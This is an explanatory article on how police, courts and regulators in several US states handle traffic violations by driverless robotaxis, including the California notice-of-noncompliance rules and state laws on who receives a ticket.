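# How traffic and sidewalk rules are enforced against vehicles and robots with no driver

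## Traffic enforcement with and without a human driver

Traffic enforcement means detecting violations of the rules of the road and imposing consequences for them. In the United States, most of it is designed for vehicles driven by a licensed person. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, and delivery robots, which carry goods along sidewalks, have no driver on board, so police, cities and regulators have had to find other ways to enforce the rules.

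Police in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, could not follow their ordinary procedure when they stopped a car with no driver. Just after midnight on Saturday, 27 September 2025, two officers looking for drunk drivers saw a robotaxi make a U-turn from a left-turn-only lane, beside a sign forbidding it. The car belonged to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Levenson and Rosenhall report in the New York Times that the officers put on their flashing lights and the car pulled over, as Waymo's cars do when they detect police lights and sirens. One officer looked in and found no one there. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) recounts what happened next, according to the other officer, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol. The driver's window rolled down, and a Waymo representative apologised at length through a speaker and promised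 to look into it. The police left without writing a ticket because, as their department put it on Facebook, its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

The joke reflected a legal rule. Officials had read California law to mean that only an actual driver can get a traffic ticket, as Hussain explains in *Can driverless cars get tickets?*. SlashGear's *Even A Driverless Waymo Car Can Get Stopped At A DUI Checkpoint* reports that San Francisco police had the same problem in 2022 with a driverless car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The state had already passed a law allowing police to send the manufacturer a report called a notice of noncompliance, but it did not take effect until 1 July 2026. Newsday (2025) reported that the San Bruno post drew more than 500 comments, many from people angry that the company had not been ticketed. Waymo said that it had reviewed the stop and taken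 "immediate steps to address this".

### How enforcement works on people

A moving violation is a breach committed while driving, such as running a red light or making an illegal U-turn. Police charge it to the driver. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* gives the argument for this practice, which is that the ticket goes to the person who broke the rule and not to an owner who was somewhere else. For a parking violation, the officer leaves the ticket on the car and the registered owner is responsible for it, so an empty robotaxi could get a ticket for illegal parking but not for an illegal U-turn.

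An officer who stops a driver for a moving violation can also let them go with a warning. A driver who is ticketed and convicted pays a fine and usually gets points on their licence. *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explains how the state counts points. Any conviction "involving the safe operation of a motor vehicle upon the highway", such as one for speeding, adds at least one point. Offences that the legislature considers more dangerous add two, and a missing licence-plate light adds none. Collisions also count if the driver was responsible, as do a Californian's convictions in other states.

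The points matter because they add up. A separate page from the California DMV gives the thresholds for an ordinary driver:

| What the DMV does | Points in 12 months | Points in 24 months | Points in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a warning letter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sends a notice that it intends to suspend | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Imposes a year's probation, with a six-month suspension | 4 | 6 | 8 |

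A further violation during probation brings another six-month suspension, and a third brings a one-year revocation. The driver can contest the action at a hearing. These penalties apply to the driver personally, whichever car they drive.

Speed cameras are enforced through owner liability, a rule that sends the penalty to the vehicle's registered owner, whoever was driving. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) allowed six cities to try the cameras and set the civil penalties: $50 for driving 11 to 15 miles per hour over the limit, $100 for 16 to 25 over, $200 for 26 or more over, and $500 for reaching 100 miles per hour. The camera photographs the rear licence plate, and the city has 15 days to send the owner a notice. A vehicle's first offence in the lowest band brings only a warning. The statute lets owners avoid liability by showing that a customer had rented the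 car or by producing a police report of its theft.

An owner who pays gets no license points or suspension because, as Bike East Bay's *California Speed Camera Bill AB 645* (2023) explains, a camera cannot confirm who was driving. Owner liability therefore makes a penalty easy to impose but keeps it light. Streetsblog California's *What was signed* reported in October 2025 that California has since adopted almost the same penalty scale for cameras in highway work zones.

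Speed camera enforcement does not require a human driver. California DMV's *Speed Safety System Pilot Program* (2023), a bulletin for autonomous vehicle companies, pointed out that the camera penalty goes to the registered owner. In the month of the San Bruno stop, the owner of a robotaxi that passed a San Francisco camera at 20 miles per hour over the limit would have owed $100 under the statute's wording, but an officer who saw the same violation would have had nobody to cite.

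### What takes the driver's place

In a robotaxi, an automated driving system made up of hardware and software does all of the driving within set conditions, with no human watching the road. People still help from a distance, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) distinguishes two roles. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but does not steer or brake. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. Both need a valid licence, which may be a foreign one. Remote drivers must also have held theirs for three years and have no points on it, so the points system still screens them, but it does not apply to the software, which does nearly all of the driving.

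Remote help is routine. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, based on Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees passenger service. That is about one stop every 200 miles, or four per hundred rides.

The operator is the company that runs the fleet. California's rules refer instead to the manufacturer, the company that equips a vehicle with the driving system and holds the permit. Waymo is both. A permit is a state regulator's authorisation for a company to test driverless vehicles on public roads or put them into service. When the Assembly's paper came out in June 2026, thirty-six companies had California permits to test with a human driver aboard, and six had received permits to test without one. In a recall, a company formally reports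 a safety defect under US federal law and fixes it, usually with a software update if the vehicle is a robotaxi.

Delivery robots are small and slow, and they travel mainly on sidewalks. Many US statutes call them personal delivery devices and set separate rules for them.

Driverless service is now large enough for rare errors to happen often. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, with more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) had counted 14 cities the month before. Service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone who downloaded the app only on 14 October, according to *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). The 20,000 cars in Stumpf's title come from a report by the news site Semafor, which cited people familiar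 with the company's plans. Tesla, which began driverless rides in 2025, operates on a much smaller scale than Waymo.

Most of the rides are probably in California. Hubbard counts 1,528,823 Waymo rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, and 33.3 million miles over the quarter. Nearly half of those miles had no passenger, so on many trips an officer would have no rider to question.

### What a ticket is for

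Police and legislators expect a traffic ticket to assign blame to someone, let that person know what they did wrong, deter them and others from doing it again, and, through license points, take the worst repeat offenders off the road.

Tickets do seem to inform and deter human drivers, even when they go to the vehicle's owner and carry no points. *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026), from San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA), compared speeds at camera sites before the programme and a year into it. The share of drivers going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit had fallen from 11 per cent to 2 per cent, and 65 per cent of those who got a warning or citation never got another. The City of Oakland's *Oakland speed cameras significantly slow drivers down, report finds* gives a weaker figure, with 51 per cent of vehicles that got one citation not getting a second.

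The fall in speeding is better evidence than the repeat figures, but the agency measured it at camera sites announced by signs, so it would also include drivers who brake for the camera and speed up afterwards. The repeat figures are harder to interpret because about 58 per cent of Oakland's citations went to owners with addresses outside the city, and some of those drivers may not have come back. *Speed Safety Camera Program* (Leng and Hornbostel, 2026) shows that 18 per cent of recipients in San Francisco got three or more notices. The points system exists for such drivers, but a camera ticket gives them no points.

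Taking drivers off the road by suspending their licences is the part of traffic enforcement that fails most completely without a licensed human, because it is hard to say what the DMV would suspend. If the DMV treated the whole driving system as a single driver, four points in twelve months would suspend all of it. A system that covers 33.3 million miles in California in a quarter would reach four points even if it drove far better than any human. If the DMV instead treated each car as a driver, a suspension would take one car off the road while the same software kept driving thousands of others. A robotaxi company's closest equivalent to a licence is its permit, which covers a whole fleet and which a regulator, not a traffic court, can take away.

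Fines can still deter violations when a car has no driver, but they have to influence a different decision. A person weighs the risk of a fine at the junction. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs, though "only if it's safe". A robotaxi company makes the comparable choice earlier, when it decides how its cars should drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because passive ones disrupt traffic in a busy city. A Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Ludwick argues, fairly, that road rules can conflict, since a driver should not block traffic either. But this means that some violations result from company policy, and a fine would have to be large enough to matter against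 the commercial value of cars that do not get stuck. California's scale of camera fines was evidently designed with household budgets in mind, since the same statute cuts the penalty by 80 per cent for people on very low incomes.

Other breaches are mistakes. The San Bruno police called the U-turn a "glitch". If they were right, nobody chose to make it, so no fine could have deterred it directly. A fine could only give the company a stronger reason to look for such faults before the police find them.

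That makes the ticket's role in informing the driver more important than it is with people, but also more likely to fail. A human driver learns of the mistake at the kerb, whereas the San Bruno officers told a company representative over a speaker. For the cars to drive differently, that representative had to pass the report on, engineers had to find the cause, and the company had to send out new software. If all of this happens, the result is better than ticketing a person, because one correction can reach the whole fleet, but if any step fails, every car keeps the fault. Waymo's spokesperson told Hussain that California's regulators already watch the company closely. The officers could only hope, as their department wrote, that "the reprogramming will keep it from making any more illegal moves".

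Blame is the easiest of the four to fix, because a legislature can name who is responsible. Hussain notes that years before the San Bruno stop, Arizona and Texas let officers cite the registered owner of a car with no human in it. Jalopnik's concern about punishing an innocent owner is much weaker when the owner also runs the driving system, but it still applies if one company owns the car, another wrote the software and a third employs the remote staff.

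## Who the law holds responsible for the driving

A state that allows driverless cars has to decide who counts as the driver and who gets the ticket. When a person is driving, these are the same person. For a robotaxi they can differ, and some legislatures have clearly settled only who counts as the driver.

### How states fill the driver's seat

North Carolina has the simplest rule. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulation of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) makes "the person in whose name the fully autonomous vehicle is registered" responsible for any moving violation. Speed cameras rely on the same kind of owner liability, but this rule also covers tickets written by police officers. Under the statute's definitions, a passenger who only chooses the destination is not an operator, so that choice does not make the passenger responsible for the driving.

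Until 1 September 2025, Texas law treated the owner of the driving system, who might not own the car, as its operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic law, even if that person was nowhere near the car. It treated the system itself as licensed. This wording appears as deleted text in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025). Under the replacement, now in the Texas Legislature's *Vehicle Operators* (2017), the driving system "is the operator of the vehicle", but the car's owner "shall be issued any citation". If the car runs under a state authorisation, the authorisation holder gets the citation instead. A company carrying passengers or goods needs an authorisation, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, so a robotaxi company is cited as the authorisation holder. People using their own cars don't need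 one and are cited as owners.

Arizona also treats the driving system as the driver and sends the ticket to someone else. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the system "is considered the driver or operator" when judging whether the car obeyed traffic law. A car can run without a human driver only if someone has given the state transportation department a written statement that, among other things, the car is capable of obeying those laws. Whoever submits the statement acknowledges that they "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if the car breaks them. Hussain describes this as citing the registered owner, but the law refers to whoever submitted the statement. They are the same if the company that submitted it also owns the cars. A 2026 bill, the Arizona State Legislature's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*, proposed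 changes to the section, including a quarterly report, but the official text did not include them in July 2026.

Under the Florida Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), an engaged automated driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator of an autonomous vehicle", whether or not anyone is inside. The section does not specify who should receive or pay a ticket.

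Tennessee has a similar rule, but under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2017), the automated driving system (ADS) counts as the driver or operator only if it is "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings". The rule covers both crash liability and traffic violations. The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* reports that legislators also changed the definition of "person" in the motor vehicle code to include "an engaged ADS". An officer in Tennessee could argue that the software is a person who can break a traffic law, although it has no money to pay a fine and no address where a ticket could be sent.

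Georgia and Nevada instead hold responsible whoever set the car moving. In the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 219* (2017), an operator includes any person who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" with the system engaged. Read literally, that could include a passenger who taps a button to start a ride. Legislators did not intend that reading, according to *SB 219* (Hicks and Ponce, 2018), a legislative history in the Georgia State University Law Review. Representative Ed Setzler told a subcommittee that the words referred to the "entity that furnishes" the vehicle and makes it available, which could be a carmaker, a technology company, a taxi company or an individual owner. The statute does not include that explanation. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 308* (2025) amended the same list of definitions but did not change the definition of "operator".

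Nevada's legislature wrote an exception for passengers into its definition of a driver. Under the Nevada Legislature's *NRS 484A.080 “Driver” defined*, the driver is a person who causes the automated driving system to engage, but a human being who does so in a fully autonomous vehicle is not the driver unless they own it. The exception only makes sense if a company can be the driver. Nevada's original rule, in the Nevada Legislature's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* from 2011, was broader and treated whoever caused the vehicle to engage as its operator.

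The law can also hold the manufacturer responsible, as California does with its notice of noncompliance. A 2017 Georgia bill text defined the "driver" as the vehicle's manufacturer whenever the system was engaged, but legislators enacted the "causes to move" wording instead. Hicks and Ponce describe a dispute that year over how far the law should favour traditional carmakers. A large carmaker had brought Georgia a bill modelled on Michigan's, and Google and Uber opposed it. Legislators then invited all three companies to negotiate a bill that any of them could use.

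### An empty robotaxi runs a red light

Suppose that an officer sees an empty robotaxi run a red light. A finance company owns the car, a software developer built the driving system and installed it, and a fleet manager runs the service, employs the remote staff and holds any state authorisation. The seven states would treat the violation differently:

| State | Name on the ticket | Which company pays |
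|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | The registered owner | Finance company |
| Texas | The authorisation holder | Fleet manager |
| Arizona | Whoever filed the written statement | Any of the three, depending on which one filed |
| Georgia | The person who caused the car to move | Probably the fleet manager |
| Nevada | The person who caused the system to engage | Probably the fleet manager |
| Florida | The driving system, if anyone | Unclear |
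| Tennessee | The driving system, if anyone | Unclear |

If one company did all three jobs, the first five rows would have the same result, so the differences matter only when separate companies do them. North Carolina's rule is the easiest for an officer to apply because the number plate identifies the owner. But the owner here is the finance company, which neither wrote the software nor sent the car out. It would have to pay and then try to recover the money from the fleet manager under their contract. North Carolina's section lacks the exception for rented cars found in California's speed camera law.

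Arizona's rule lets the companies decide among themselves who will get the tickets, since any "person" can file the statement. In Texas, the developer can sign the statement that the cars are able to obey traffic law, but the tickets still go to the authorisation holder.

In Tennessee, responsibility might depend on whether the fleet manager followed the developer's instructions. If the manager ignored them, for example by running the car in weather the developer had ruled out, the system would arguably not count as the driver, and the officer would have to look for someone else. An officer in Florida would need to look elsewhere in state law to find out who must pay. California would send its notice to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on remote staff, defines a company that installs autonomous technology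 in a finished car as that technology's manufacturer.

None of the three companies would get points, because points go on a person's driving licence. Most of the seven legislatures have also removed any need for a licence. Georgia exempts both the system and its operator, North Carolina exempts the operator, and the Florida Legislature's *322.015 Exemption* (2025) exempts driverless cars from the state's whole driver-licence chapter. Wording that Texas deleted in 2025 treated the system as licensed, which might have let someone argue that a court could suspend the software's notional licence. The current text requires no licence. It is less clear whether a private owner in North Carolina would get points, because that person is responsible for the car's moving violations and may well hold a licence, and the section on driverless cars contains no rule about points.

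Whoever gets the ticket can contest it, though a company has to do so through a lawyer or other representative. A company might be better equipped to defend itself than most drivers. Texas requires a recording device in every driverless car, and the company would know far more than the officer about what its system had detected. If the ticket names the software, it is unclear who could contest it, since software cannot enter a plea.

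### What police outside California have done

Shortly after 11 a.m. on 19 June 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove the wrong way and ran a red light, according to an Arizona Republic report summarised in *Watch Phoenix police officer pull over driverless car going wrong way*. A police officer pulled up behind it and turned on his lights. "I light it up and it takes off in the intersection," he told a Waymo support representative, according to The Independent's *Nobody's home*. The car stopped in a parking lot on the other side. Police1 reports that the officer also told the representative the car had gone into opposing lanes in a construction area, "which is really bad".

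Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs. It said the car had entered an empty oncoming lane, could not get back for about 30 seconds, and then moved forward to clear the intersection. The representative promised to review the video. Police entered "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER" in their dispatch records, according to Police1, and confirmed to The Independent that they had cited no one.

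Arizona law already allowed police to ticket the company that had filed the statement for the car, so the officer did not need to cite a computer. The Arizona State Legislature's *Department of public safety; law enforcement protocols; law enforcement interaction plan* requires the state's police protocol to cover how companies provide contact information for "insurance and citation purposes". Phoenix police gave different accounts of why they had not used this power. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police*, they said they can cite Waymo but do not often need to. A police spokesperson had also called ticketing the company "not feasible", according to a Verge report preserved as TechYes' *Phoenix waymo car pulled over traffic stop oncoming lane police*.

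The obstacle to a ticket in Phoenix therefore seems to have been practical, whereas the San Bruno police believed they could ticket only a human driver or operator, as Claims Journal's *California Police Pulled Over A Waymo for An Illegal U-Turn* (2025) reports. Neither stop led to a ticket, so no judge considered Waymo's explanation about the signs in Phoenix. The explanation may have been good, but a human driver would probably have had to give it in court.

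Phoenix New Times obtained 15 months of older police crash reports from the nearby suburbs of Tempe and Chandler. It found that a driverless Waymo had caused a collision in October 2020 by stopping unexpectedly in the middle of the road. Waymo said that such malfunctions were rare. In another crash that year, a police officer blamed a rear-end collision on a Waymo vehicle's sudden stop, but the officer received the citation. Police can still give an ordinary ticket to a human driver who crashes with one of these cars, even though they are unsure how to ticket the car.

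In Austin, tickets for driverless cars go to the registered owner, "which is typically a corporation", Stacy McKenzie of the Austin Municipal Court told Axios for *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). The court then has to work out which corporate representative to summon and deal with the company through its lawyers. McKenzie said the court also has "limited mechanisms" for making a company obey its orders. A court can usually threaten a human defendant with arrest or the loss of a licence. Waymo told Axios that it "pays valid tickets issued for our vehicles, like any other driver", so the court's limited power may not matter much yet, but it would matter more if a company ignored the court.

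McKenzie's description also differs slightly from the 2025 statute, under which a commercial operator's tickets go to the authorisation holder. The difference would matter only if a company other than the authorisation holder owned the cars, in which case the court would need to know which company to summon.

### Arguments over company responsibility

The argument for strict company responsibility, which makes the company liable whether or not anyone was careless, is that it is simple and reaches whoever can fix the fault. Hicks and Ponce report that Georgia's legislators wanted "single-point accountability", with one party answering for the car no matter how many had helped put it on the road. Companies were willing to accept liability because they wanted the industry to grow. For traffic tickets this was a small concession, since an ordinary fine costs a robotaxi company very little. But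 it meant that police and courts would not have to work out which company was to blame.

The company that is easiest to identify is not always the one that can fix the fault. Under North Carolina's very simple rule, the ticket could go to a finance company that has never seen the software. The Texas rule seems better. The authorisation holder is easy to identify and controls whether the cars go out, and although it may not be able to rewrite the software, it can insist that its supplier does. A company that writes the software and runs the fleet can do both, which is partly why these rules look more satisfactory when applied to Waymo than they might in an industry where different companies did these jobs.

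One objection is that legislators wrote traffic offences for human conduct. A red light is an easy case, since the car either crossed on red or did not. The Phoenix car, which drove through the intersection with a police car behind it, is a harder one. A person who did that might be charged with fleeing the police, but that charge normally depends on intent, and there is no sign that anyone at Waymo intended to flee. Police procedure also requires someone to receive the ticket, and an empty car has no one to do so. Under Georgia's House Bill 308, a person who gets a ticket may sign it, and if they refuse, the officer writes "Refusal to Sign" on it and gives it to them.

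Legislatures have mostly answered this objection by adapting the driver's duties one at a time. Arizona treats the system as satisfying "electronically all physical acts" required of a driver. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* has a similar rule, with an exception for acts that "by their nature can have no application" to software. After a crash in Georgia or North Carolina, the car can meet many of the driver's duties by staying at the scene while it or its operator contacts the police. Humans are still responsible for duties concerning the car's occupants. Georgia makes occupants responsible for seat belts, North Carolina makes parents responsible for child restraints, and a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives describes citations for a parent, guardian or other accompanying adult. Texas goes further by allowing its Public Safety Commission to exempt automated vehicles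 from a particular traffic law if this will not put the public at risk.

This approach works well for rules about where a car may go and when it must stop. It is less convincing for an offence such as reckless driving, which depends on the driver's attitude to danger. To decide whether a robotaxi had driven recklessly, a court would probably have to examine what the company knew about the fault in its cars and why it kept them on the road. That is a much bigger inquiry than traffic courts usually undertake.

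The Florida and Tennessee provisions can fairly be criticized for deeming software to be the driver without naming anyone who can pay. Arizona's law and the current Texas law avoid this problem because they also specify who receives the ticket. Treating the system as the driver is meant to protect people who were not driving. The Florida Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2017) had defined the operator as whoever caused the technology to engage, which for a robotaxi might have included a passenger or a junior employee. The legislature replaced that rule in 2019. Nevada and North Carolina protect passengers without calling the software a driver, so the label alone does little for a state that wants someone to pay.

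Remote staff complicate the question because sometimes a person has caused the violation. Suppose a robotaxi stopped at a red light, requested help, and went through because a remote assistant wrongly told it to. The system was still driving, so the ticket would probably go to whoever would have received it if the software had made the mistake alone. A remote driver who steered the car through the light could well count as its driver in Georgia and Nevada, whose ordinary definitions of a driver include anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. That person might also have a driving licence that could receive points.

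Even so, there are good reasons not to hold the individual worker responsible first. State senator Dave Cortese, the author of California's SB 1246, argues in the committee's analysis that remote operators are "responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time" and do not need a California licence. The June 2026 version of the bill would have required manufacturers to employ enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call. If a remote assistant gives bad advice because too many cars need help at once, ticketing the assistant does not fix the staffing, but the company can retrain the assistant, hire more people or reduce the number of cars on the road. The argument is weaker for a remote driver, since a bus driver who runs a red light usually cannot pass the ticket to the bus company.

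A model law for states to adopt offers a neater solution to several of these problems. The University of Alabama's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022) explains that under the act, a company called an "automated-driving provider" designates the vehicles it will answer for and legally becomes their driver. Tickets then go to a company that has volunteered for the role rather than to software, which cannot pay them. Automated operation continues until a human driver or operator "other than the automated-driving provider" ends it, so the provider apparently could not escape responsibility by having its remote staff take over the driving.

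## California's notice of noncompliance, step by step

In early 2024, California's Assembly Bill 1777 proposed letting police send companies ordinary traffic tickets, roughly as Arizona does. The final law replaced the ticket with a notice of noncompliance, a report that the manufacturer must pass on to the DMV.

### How the ticket became a notice

Assembly Member Ting introduced the bill on 3 January 2024, and the Assembly had amended it three times by mid-May, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024) explains that under the April version, the manufacturer would get the citation for a moving violation whenever the automated driving system was engaged, even if someone was sitting in the driver's seat. If the system was off, the driver would get the citation.

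The company could contest the citation. After a conviction, it would have 60 days to fix any technical error that caused the violation. Ting argued that the bill would "treat driverless cars as if there was a real person behind the wheel".

The committee's analysis identified places where that comparison did not hold. It was unclear how a licence point would apply to a driverless car, or what would happen if a company missed the 60-day deadline. Companies also certify that their cars can follow all the rules of the road before they get a permit to put them into service. In theory, a citable offence would therefore be "proof of a violation of their operating permit", and one illegal U-turn could have put a whole fleet's permit in doubt.

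The notice probably replaced the citation after 16 May, because the bill's version of that date proposed only one new section of the Vehicle Code, 38751, and the notice is in section 38752. The bill became law on 27 September 2024. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice identifies an "alleged violation" by a vehicle with its autonomous technology engaged. The section does not provide for a conviction or set a 60-day deadline for repairs. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, so a notice alone does not put a company's permit in doubt.

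Legislators left most of the procedure to the DMV, and the section could not take effect until the department issued regulations. The DMV published a first draft on 30 August 2024, before the bill became law. It formally proposed the regulations in April 2025, revised them twice after public comment, and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the date police could start issuing notices, but the regulations give 1 July.

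The rule appears twice in almost identical words. Section 227.68 applies to companies testing their cars, and section 228.42 applies to companies with a deployment permit, which lets them put cars into public service.

### What the officer does

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on a Friday an officer sees an empty robotaxi run a red light. The officer can choose whether to write a notice. City police, sheriff's deputies and the highway patrol can issue notices, but only for violations they observed, so a passer-by's video would probably not be enough.

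An officer who pulls the car over must state their name and department under section 228.42 of California DMV's rules, though the only listener may be a remote employee. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, says the officer may also tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers. The company's first responder interaction plan, a guide for police and fire crews dealing with its vehicles, shows where those papers are kept. If an employee comes to the scene, the officer can hand them the notice.

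The notice must state the alleged violation, its date, time and location, and the car's licence plate, and confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department revised the form before police began using it. Officers must now give GPS coordinates as well as the name of the road, and "Human Driver" replaces the engineering term "Fall Back Ready User".

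To confirm that the technology was engaged in a test car with someone in the driver's seat, the officer has to check an indicator in the cabin or look for the turquoise lamps that a 2025 law allows these cars to carry. If the car was empty, a remote driver could have been steering it, so the officer would have to ask the company.

If the officer cannot stop the car, perhaps because it is on the far side of a busy junction, the officer has 72 hours from the incident to send the notice to both the DMV and the manufacturer. The DMV made companies add a postal address to their interaction plans for this purpose.

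The officer can also mark the notice for priority review if the car's driving reasonably suggested "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". That description would fit most cars that run a red light, so unless officers mark notices sparingly, priority review may not do much to separate the worst incidents from the rest.

### What the company does

The manufacturer must file the notice with the DMV through an electronic template within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review. The act counted the time from when the officer issued the notice, but let the DMV choose a different time limit. Manufacturers pointed out that a mailed notice might take days to arrive, so the DMV chose to count from receipt instead. It also accepted that a company that never receives a notice has not broken the rule. In return, companies must keep their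 contact details accurate and ensure officers can reach the place where the papers go.

Neither section defines receipt, so the deadline is unclear when an officer leaves the notice in an empty car. If the company counts as receiving the notice when the officer leaves it, the deadline for the Friday night violation is 11 p.m. on Monday. If the company counts as receiving it when an employee finds it at the depot at 6 a.m. on Saturday, the deadline is 6 a.m. on Tuesday. An employee might take much longer to find it. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a Waymo driving around San Francisco on 10 November with a parking ticket still attached to its windscreen.

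After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to report its own alleged violation. The Assembly's paper criticises the rules because police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice and have no clear way to check that the company has filed one. This is right about traffic stops, but when there was no stop, the officer must send the DMV a copy, so the DMV can notice if the company's own filing is missing.

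According to the DMV's memo, a company that reports a red-light violation late, or not at all, may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The rules set no specific penalty for running the light.

### What the DMV can find out

The notice contains only one officer's account, but the DMV can ask the manufacturer for much more. Section 228.42 mentions technical information about the sensors, the car's speed and acceleration, the driving system's braking and steering commands, and camera footage showing what the system was tracking. An engineer could use this to work out whether the car missed the red light, mistook it for another colour, or detected it correctly and went through anyway, since each fault would need a different repair.

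The audio and video on the list run from the start of the traffic stop until the company receives the notice, so they don't show the car running the light. The DMV could ask for earlier footage because the list is not exhaustive, but neither section requires the company to have kept any. The rules are stricter for collisions, where a deployed car must be able to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before the crash and the company must preserve the data for three years. For an ordinary violation, the surviving evidence may depend on how long the company chooses to keep its recordings and how quickly the DMV asks for them.

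The DMV can also investigate beyond the single incident. Under section 228.44, it can send the company a preliminary information notice after a notice of noncompliance, any other Vehicle Code violation, or a credible report from the public. The company may then have to identify "all incidents of the type described", give the software version in each car, and explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. The DMV can also seek the same details through a formal request for information under section 228.46.

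Neither one has a fixed deadline for a response. The DMV proposed deadlines but dropped them after companies objected that they would not have enough time to investigate. A company must now make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. The DMV can demand a quicker answer if it believes there may be an imminent hazard, and its rule for deployed fleets gives running a red light as an example. The DMV can also suspend the permit of a company that does not respond.

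### What can follow, and what cannot

A notice has no automatic consequences. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit, but an ordinary traffic violation is not one of the listed grounds. The closest is a finding that the company's operations pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV must normally give a company with a deployment permit 30 days' written warning, though it can act at once against an imminent hazard. A restriction can be narrower than a suspension. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV's announcement of the rules, mentions limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

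The company can request a hearing on an order against its permit, but not on the notice. The DMV's director, or a staff member the director appoints, conducts the hearing. It covers only the listed reasons for acting against a permit, so whether the car ran the light would matter only if it affected one of those reasons.

The act preserves the manufacturer's ability to "contest the nature or occurrence of an alleged violation", but neither the act nor the two sections on notices provide a forum for doing so. The company could presumably object when it files the notice or answers the DMV's questions, but no judge would decide who was right. The company therefore avoids a conviction, but has no obvious way to clear its record even if it has a good defence.

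The differences between an ordinary ticket, Ting's April 2024 bill and the notice are considerable:

| | Ticket to a human driver | April 2024 bill | Notice since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The driver | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who decides whether the violation happened | A court, if the driver contests it | A court, if the company contests it | Nobody, unless the DMV investigates |
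| Fine | Yes | Apparently as for a human driver | None |
| Duty to correct the fault | None | Within 60 days of a conviction | None specific to the notice |
| Effect on permission to drive | Points, then possible suspension | Unclear | Permit action if the DMV finds a listed reason |

### Arguments over a notice without a penalty

Critics complained soon after the act passed that it did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice, or to one that failed to report it. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported at the time that the DMV would work out the details, including any penalties. The DMV has since dealt with failures to report. The complaint about notices still stands, since the Assembly's June 2026 paper found no specified penalties for receiving one and described it as unclear what action, if any, the DMV might take.

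The DMV's draft of the testing rule included a separate enforcement clause, but the agency deleted it because other sections already gave it power over permits. That is a reasonable legal explanation, but companies and police still don't know how many notices would be too many. A points scale for fleets, like the one for human drivers, would probably have to count notices per million miles.

Companies may also be less careful if they expect a notice to cost them nothing. But an ordinary fine would have been small for them, so losing the conviction and the 60-day deadline matters more. A conviction would have established that the violation happened, and the deadline would have required the company to correct the fault. The April bill set no penalty for missing the deadline, but a city or a journalist could at least have asked whether the company had met it.

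An officer who fills in a form, finds the GPS coordinates and leaves the notice in an empty car may never hear what happened next. Some officers might decide that reporting the next violation is not worth the effort.

The DMV's announcement said the new rules allow police to "cite" companies for moving violations, which makes the notice sound more like a ticket than it is. The announcement also said the notice enhances "visibility", which is a better defence of it. The DMV receives notices from the whole state and can look for a pattern, whereas a traffic court sees one violation at a time, usually from one local police force.

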